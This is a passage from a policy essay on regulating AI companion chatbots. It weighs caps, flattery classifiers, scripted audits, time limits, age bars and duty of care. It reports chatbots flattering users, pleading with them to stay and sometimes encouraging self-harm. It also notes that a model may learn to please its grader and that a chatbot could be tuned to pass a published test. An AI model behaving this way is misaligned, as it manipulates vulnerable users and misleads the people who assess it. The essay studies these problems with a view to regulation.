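| Price or spending cap | Yes | Adverts, dearer subscriptions | Yes | Little |
| Slower replies | Yes | Longer replies, more notifications | Yes | Fluent conversation |
| Ban on card draws and login rewards | Yes | Random free gifts | Yes | Little |
| Ban on flattery or pleading | Only roughly | Subtler wording | By sampling or scripted tests | Some warmth |
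| Testing before release | Only what the test covers | Tuning to the test, later updates | Yes, if the outsider sets the test | Faster improvements |
| Binding time limit | Yes | A second account or app | Yes | Company at a bad moment |
| Self-exclusion | Yes | Apps outside the register | Yes | Access and some privacy |
| Disclosure | Yes | Small print | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Duty to check on users | Only roughly | Choosing not to look | Only with the firm's records | Privacy |
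| Age bar | Yes | A false age, another app | Yes | Support for some teenagers |

### Price caps and slower play

Fewer spins on a slot machine mean smaller losses, but a chatbot user on a flat subscription saves no money by sending fewer messages. Cutting back may or may not help them sleep better. Slower replies might not shorten sessions, since people can wait holding their phones.

A cap on subscription prices would change what users pay but not how long they chat. If firms replaced the lost income with adverts, which earn more the longer a user stays, the cap could give them a reason to encourage longer chats. A cap makes more sense for in-app currency, where spending has no natural limit. With a cap of $50 a month, someone who would have bought 100 card draws at $2 each would save $150 and could still chat as much as before. The firm might respond with a $200 subscription that includes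 the draws, but the user would at least see the full price before paying.

### Features that nobody programmed

Developers write specific code for card draws and daily gems, so a regulator can name these features, find them and order their removal. Variable rewards within a conversation may have no such code to remove. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists intermittent rewards among the risky features of chatbots and says that a language model's varied and unpredictable replies can themselves trigger a reward response, as a game does. If so, a chatbot could work a little like a slot machine without anyone having designed a payout schedule. A ban on unpredictable rewards, read literally, would then cover every reply. Legislators could limit the ban to rewards that the firm schedules, such as points, gifts and unprompted messages.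 A regulator could enforce this narrower ban, but it would not cover the replies themselves.

Rules that depend on intent have a similar problem. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that human-like qualities often arise from language itself, and that developers may not fully control them. A rule about results avoids this problem, but it has to set an acceptable rate of flattery, and someone has to measure how often a chatbot flatters its users.

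### Measuring flattery

Regulators can enforce the British rule against celebrating losses by comparing the payout with the stake. Flattery has no such test, so enforcing a ban on it across all messages would require a classifier, a program that reads and labels messages and is usually another language model.

Suppose a companion app sends 1,000,000 messages, of which 1 per cent are flattering. A classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 messages correctly and 49,500 wrongly, so about 85 per cent of the flagged messages are not flattering. A regulator could hardly fine a firm over one flagged message. A firm that blocked every flagged message would delete more than five harmless messages for each flattering one.

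Estimating the overall rate is easier than judging single messages, because the errors are partly predictable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction, which amounts to this:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the classifier flags 5.85 per cent of messages, and (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) gives the correct rate of 1 per cent. However, the regulator would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from hand-labelled messages. If it estimated 4 per cent instead of 5, the formula would give 2.2 per cent, more than twice the true rate. If it estimated 6 per cent, the result would be negative. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 hand-labelled harmless messages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction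 becomes unstable when the classifier is weak.

Real classifiers may well be weaker than the one in the example. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots use long-term memories, compared its sycophancy classifier with human labels on 50 samples. The reported accuracy implies that the classifier caught 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. At those rates, the example's million messages would produce about 8,000 true alarms and 260,000 false ones. Nineteen replies are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, but the result suggests that the example's 5 per cent is optimistic.

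Classifiers also disagree about which responses are sycophantic. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which one model labelled 6.67 per cent of a set of responses sycophantic and another labelled 35.30 per cent of the same set. The second model sometimes made plain mistakes. For example, it labelled a reply sycophantic for saying that camels' humps mostly store fat, though the reply was correcting a common misconception.

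People do better, but not by as much as a court might want. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), human raters agreed with each other 75.2 per cent of the time on whether a reply took the user's side. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) used a stricter definition, in which the user must signal a view, the reply must move towards it, and the answer must become less sound as a result. Three raters agreed on 86.1 per cent of final labels, but they judged only 48 exchanges, and two of them had co-written the paper.

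Comparisons of sycophancy over time are more reliable than absolute rates. The classifiers in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* gave different estimates of how much sycophancy there was, but mostly similar estimates of how it changed when the researchers adjusted the model. A regulator could therefore require that a new version be no more sycophantic than the last, as measured by the same classifier.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) contains both kinds of figure. The company's classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The 9 per cent is a share of these conversations, though Ambrose cites it as a share of Claude's answers. If the classifier had the error rates in the example above, the true figure would be 4.7 per cent. Anthropic also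 reports that sycophancy in relationship guidance halved in its next model. That is better evidence of a change, but Anthropic used versions of Claude to grade replies both during training and in the test, so part of the improvement may come from the new model learning to write replies that the grader scores highly.

### Sampling and scripted conversations

A regulator that only wants the rate of flattering messages can estimate it from a random sample instead of classifying a million messages. If people read 2,000 and find 20 flattering ones, the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. However, those people would be reading strangers' private conversations. Relying on users who volunteer their chats would protect privacy, but volunteers may have unusual conversations.

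A firm's own report of zero problems is not enough to show that its chatbot has none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge of customer-transaction chatbots that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure people found. The judge found no failures in one set of conversations, but that result alone did not put an upper limit on how many there were.

Scripted conversations avoid the privacy problem because the user is invented. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each user had a condition, such as depression or mania, and an aim, such as getting permission to do something risky or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Another model scored the replies. Concerning behaviour increased as conversations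 went on, and it rose earlier and faster when the user wanted to rely on the chatbot emotionally. Simulated users without a mental health problem received fewer concerning replies.

Clinicians who rated some of the exchanges agreed slightly more with the automated judge (r = 0.49) than with each other (r = 0.41). That is reassuring about the judge, but it also means that the clinicians' ratings are a loose standard. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and could stop once they got one, so the results show how a chatbot can fail and which chatbots fail more readily, but not how often real users encounter these failures.

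Testing a chatbot in many short conversations doesn't show how it affects someone over a long period. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and found that the models avoided the specified harms in 53.1 per cent of evaluations. Experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed. But each conversation had only six turns, and a companion that slowly draws someone away from their friends may do nothing alarming in so few. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* suggests that tests without any history can make a chatbot look better than it is. Simulated users also differ from real people. Those in *CompanionSim* (2026) wrote much longer messages until the researchers told them to be brief.

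Scripted tests work best at moments that are easy to define in a rule, such as a goodbye, a cancellation or a request for payment. A tester can say goodbye 300 times and count how often the chatbot replies with a plea to stay. If it never does, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 1 per cent. A rule could require a chatbot to answer a clear goodbye with one short farewell that contains no question, plea or teaser. The rule would also have to cover the following hour, because the chatbot could otherwise send the plea as a notification. Users would lose very little, because anyone who changes their mind can keep typing.

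General flattery is a worse target for regulation, partly because it may not cause the harm that people expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or share money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat, apparently because the advice also contained useful information. A more flattering version weakened this effect, but its users still didn't end up further apart than people who had no chat.

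These were not decisions about leaving a partner or stopping medication. JCOTS also cites an experiment with 3,000 people in which uncritical affirmation from a chatbot made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. Flattery could therefore damage relationships without distorting investment choices, which is a reason to measure its effects on relationships before banning a flattering tone.

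### Testing before release

Testing before release suits behaviour that comes from training, because testers can judge what a chatbot does without knowing why it does it. A Utah law that Ambrose praises requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental health chatbots, and requires testing to ensure that the chatbots' output poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require child safety by design and independent audits.

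A slot machine's odds can stay the same after inspection, but a firm can change a companion overnight, so an examiner would have to repeat tests after major updates. Firms could also tune a chatbot to do well on a published test script, so the examiner should keep some scripts secret and vary them. Small firms would find this testing expensive. According to Roeingh, the EU's proposed KIDS Act would require risk assessments before release and monitoring afterwards, but would exempt micro and small enterprises from the monitoring. That exemption is risky when applied to companions, because dependence may take months to appear and a firm with few staff can have many users.

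### Limits that users set for themselves

If an adult keeps chatting until 3 a.m. and wishes they didn't, a binding limit could close the app at 11 p.m. and keep it closed until morning. Anyone can check whether the app closes and reopens on time.

The drawback of a night-time cut-off is that a companion may be most useful at 2 a.m., when nobody else is awake. Teo and colleagues suggest that the benefits and harms of human-likeness both increase with its degree, so reducing it to limit the harms would also reduce the benefits. A limit that users choose handles this better than a ban, because only those who asked for it lose the comfort. The app should still show crisis contacts after the cut-off.

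Switching is harder to prevent with chatbots than with gambling, because a user who reaches a limit can open a free general assistant instead of having to find another operator. Ambrose proposes that phones and computers carry a "child flag", which a parent sets once and every app can read. A similar signal could send an adult's chosen cut-off time to every chatbot on a device. The user could still get round it with a second device, but the effort of fetching one may be enough to deter someone who wants to stop.

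Self-exclusion needs more changes. Britain's gambling register works because licensed firms have to check it, and companion firms aren't licensed. Many people also couldn't exclude themselves from ChatGPT without losing a tool they use at work. They would need to block particular features, such as romance, unprompted messages and memory of personal matters, and keep the rest. A register of these choices would be sensitive, so a firm should learn only that a feature must stay off for an account.

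JCOTS proposes a milder restriction for all users. By default, chatbots would limit sycophancy and exclude simulated empathy and sexual or romantic conversation. Adults could still switch on the intimate version after creating an account. But the people most drawn to an intimate companion are also the most likely to switch it on, so the default would mainly protect those who drift into a relationship without meaning to.

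### Telling users something new

Disclosure costs little, is easy to check and barely restricts users, but most of them already know that a chatbot is AI. The payday experiment suggests that showing users their total time would work better than a notice telling them so. JCOTS recommends a usage summary at the end of each session, which could read, "You have spent 31 hours here this month, nine of them after midnight." Even users who know that they stay up too late may be surprised by the number. Nobody has shown that such a summary would change their behaviour, but a firm could easily test it on half its users.

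### Checking on users

A payday lender can check a borrower's income before making a loan, but a companion firm can learn much less at sign-up because some of the risk develops later. Teo and colleagues use the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for those that arise during the relationship and that no one could fully specify in advance. A companion firm's duty to check for risk would therefore have to continue for as long as the person uses the product.

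As with flattery, a detector of suicide risk can raise mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. Fraser and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT interactions involve suicidal thoughts or intent. If 1,500 of every million users were at risk and a detector had the error rates in the flattery example, it would find 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 50,000 others. That is tolerable if the firm only shows flagged users a link to a helpline, but not if it sends the police, who would go to about 37 homes by mistake for each at-risk person correctly identified. Firms should therefore reserve drastic steps for the clearest cases.

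Detection also achieves little if the chatbot responds badly. JCOTS describes a study of chat logs from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4 per cent of cases, and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10 per cent. These users were far from typical, but such a duty is meant to protect people like them.

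Firms could also monitor hours of use, night-time use and repeated attempts to delete an account, all without reading messages. These signs suggest a problem but don't prove one. A law that applies only when a firm knows of a problem would reward firms for not looking, so the duty has to include checking for problems.

### Age bars

Age bars are known to fail when children lie about their age. With Ambrose's child flag, adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents set it.

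Displacement may be less harmful here than in gambling, because a teenager who can't open a companion app will probably turn to a general assistant, which may be safer. In a test cited by JCOTS, general chatbots responded appropriately to simulated teenage emergencies more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for companion apps. The ban would still deprive some teenagers of something they value. In a survey by Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, nearly 40 per cent of teenage companion users said they had used skills practised with a chatbot in their real relationships.

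### Which tools free speech law threatens

In the United States, the strength of the speech objection depends on the tool. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, disputes objections such as Ambrose's, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened technology companies' free speech claims, especially against measures to protect children. He adds that chatbots respond to individual users and are not "modern public squares". But the measures he defends are accounts, age checks, parental oversight and transparency, none of which dictates what a chatbot says. Even if he is right, bans on flattery, opinions and pleading remain open to challenge on speech grounds. JCOTS notes that users may also have a right to hear what a chatbot generates, so they could raise their own objection. Spending caps and bans on paid card draws are easier to defend because they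 regulate a sale.

### How firms could get round the rules

Firms don't yet need elaborate schemes like those of the skill-machine makers, because many chatbot laws contain exemptions they can use.

| Route | Counter-measure | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Call the product a general assistant | Define a companion by what it can do | Rules reach many harmless uses |
| Call it a game | Exempt only characters that stay within the game's subject | Some games are about relationships |
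| Call it a wellness app | Attach clinical testing to the claim | "Wellness" is a vague promise |
| Let users create the characters | Hold the platform responsible for what it hosts | Millions of characters to check |
| Operate from abroad | Put duties on app stores and payment firms | Websites and cryptocurrency |
| Offer the model as a download | Put duties on the sites that distribute models | Copies already on people's computers |

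The first route matters most. JCOTS cites a British finding that only 5 per cent of people who use AI for emotional support use chatbots sold for companionship. A law that covers only those products would not cover the chatbots used by the other 95 per cent. In Tech Policy Press, McStay makes the same objection to Britain's planned ban.

JCOTS suggests basing exemptions on a chatbot's design instead of its purpose. A chatbot could be exempt if users can't talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, or if it can't resume earlier conversations from memory. A shop's customer-service bot would be exempt without anyone having to decide whether it is a companion. A firm that wanted to avoid the law would have to remove a risky feature, which would benefit the public. But an exemption should require both conditions, because otherwise a companion that remembers every conversation could qualify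 by ending each session just before the three-hour limit.

When users create the characters, a platform can blame them if a character acts like a jealous or suicidal lover. A regulator can't check every character, but a few popular ones probably account for much of the use. It could run scripted tests on the 100 most popular and a random sample of the rest.

Downloadable models are the hardest to control. Australia's code covers the platforms that distribute them, but it can't remove copies already on people's computers. This gap is less serious than it looks because running a model at home removes the commercial pressure to prolong use. No seller is sending notifications, charging for affection or testing which farewell keeps the user longest. The model may still flatter the user or mishandle a crisis.

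### Accountability for the relationship

Fraser and colleagues think most regulation concentrates too much on "locks and blocks". Locks, such as age bars, keep people out, and blocks stop particular outputs. In their view, both are necessary but insufficient, because the harm rarely comes from one message. They would add measures aimed at the user's relationship with the chatbot, such as moving a distressed user to a less emotive model or bringing in a parent. They also want firms to have a general duty of care, because they think a firm that profits from people's reliance should owe them more in return. Firms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests, even if they already followed every specific rule.

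The argument for a duty of care is strong where a list of banned designs may miss a harmful one, as with the "one more thing" farewell that New York's law may not cover. Suppose a firm tests two farewells and finds that one keeps people awake even though they have asked to cut down their use. A duty of care would apply because the firm knew about this effect, even if no legislator had thought to ban that farewell.

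But the duty depends on foreseeable harm, and the evidence of harm is thin. Fraser and colleagues accept that the known deaths do not show that companions generally cause such outcomes. A court would also struggle to determine the "best interests" of a widower who talks to a companion for four hours a day and says it is the best part of his life. Ambrose objects that vague duties lead to expensive lawsuits and cause firms to block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders. British experience partly supports her. According to Fraser and colleagues, the UK set out to create a broad duty for online platforms but, under pressure for clarity, ended up with fairly specific rules.

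Enforcement is also difficult. Unlike British bookmakers, companion firms have no licences to lose. JCOTS notes that state attorneys general are short of resources and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. Fraser and colleagues prefer Australia's arrangement, in which the industry drafts a code and a regulator approves and enforces it. Britain's loot box principles show why enforcement matters, since the games industry drafted them but nobody could enforce them.

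A narrower duty would keep most of the proposal's value. Firms would have to track signs of dependence, run trials of features they have reason to suspect of causing it, give the results to a regulator and act on what they find. An outsider could check whether a firm had looked for dependence and how it responded, without first defining where attachment becomes dependence. The duty should also cover how firms change or remove companions, because users of Replika and GPT-4o suffered when firms did so abruptly.

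The danger of this version is that finding out which features make people dependent also teaches a firm how to increase that dependence. The regulator would therefore need to see the results of each trial and which version of the feature the firm released afterward.
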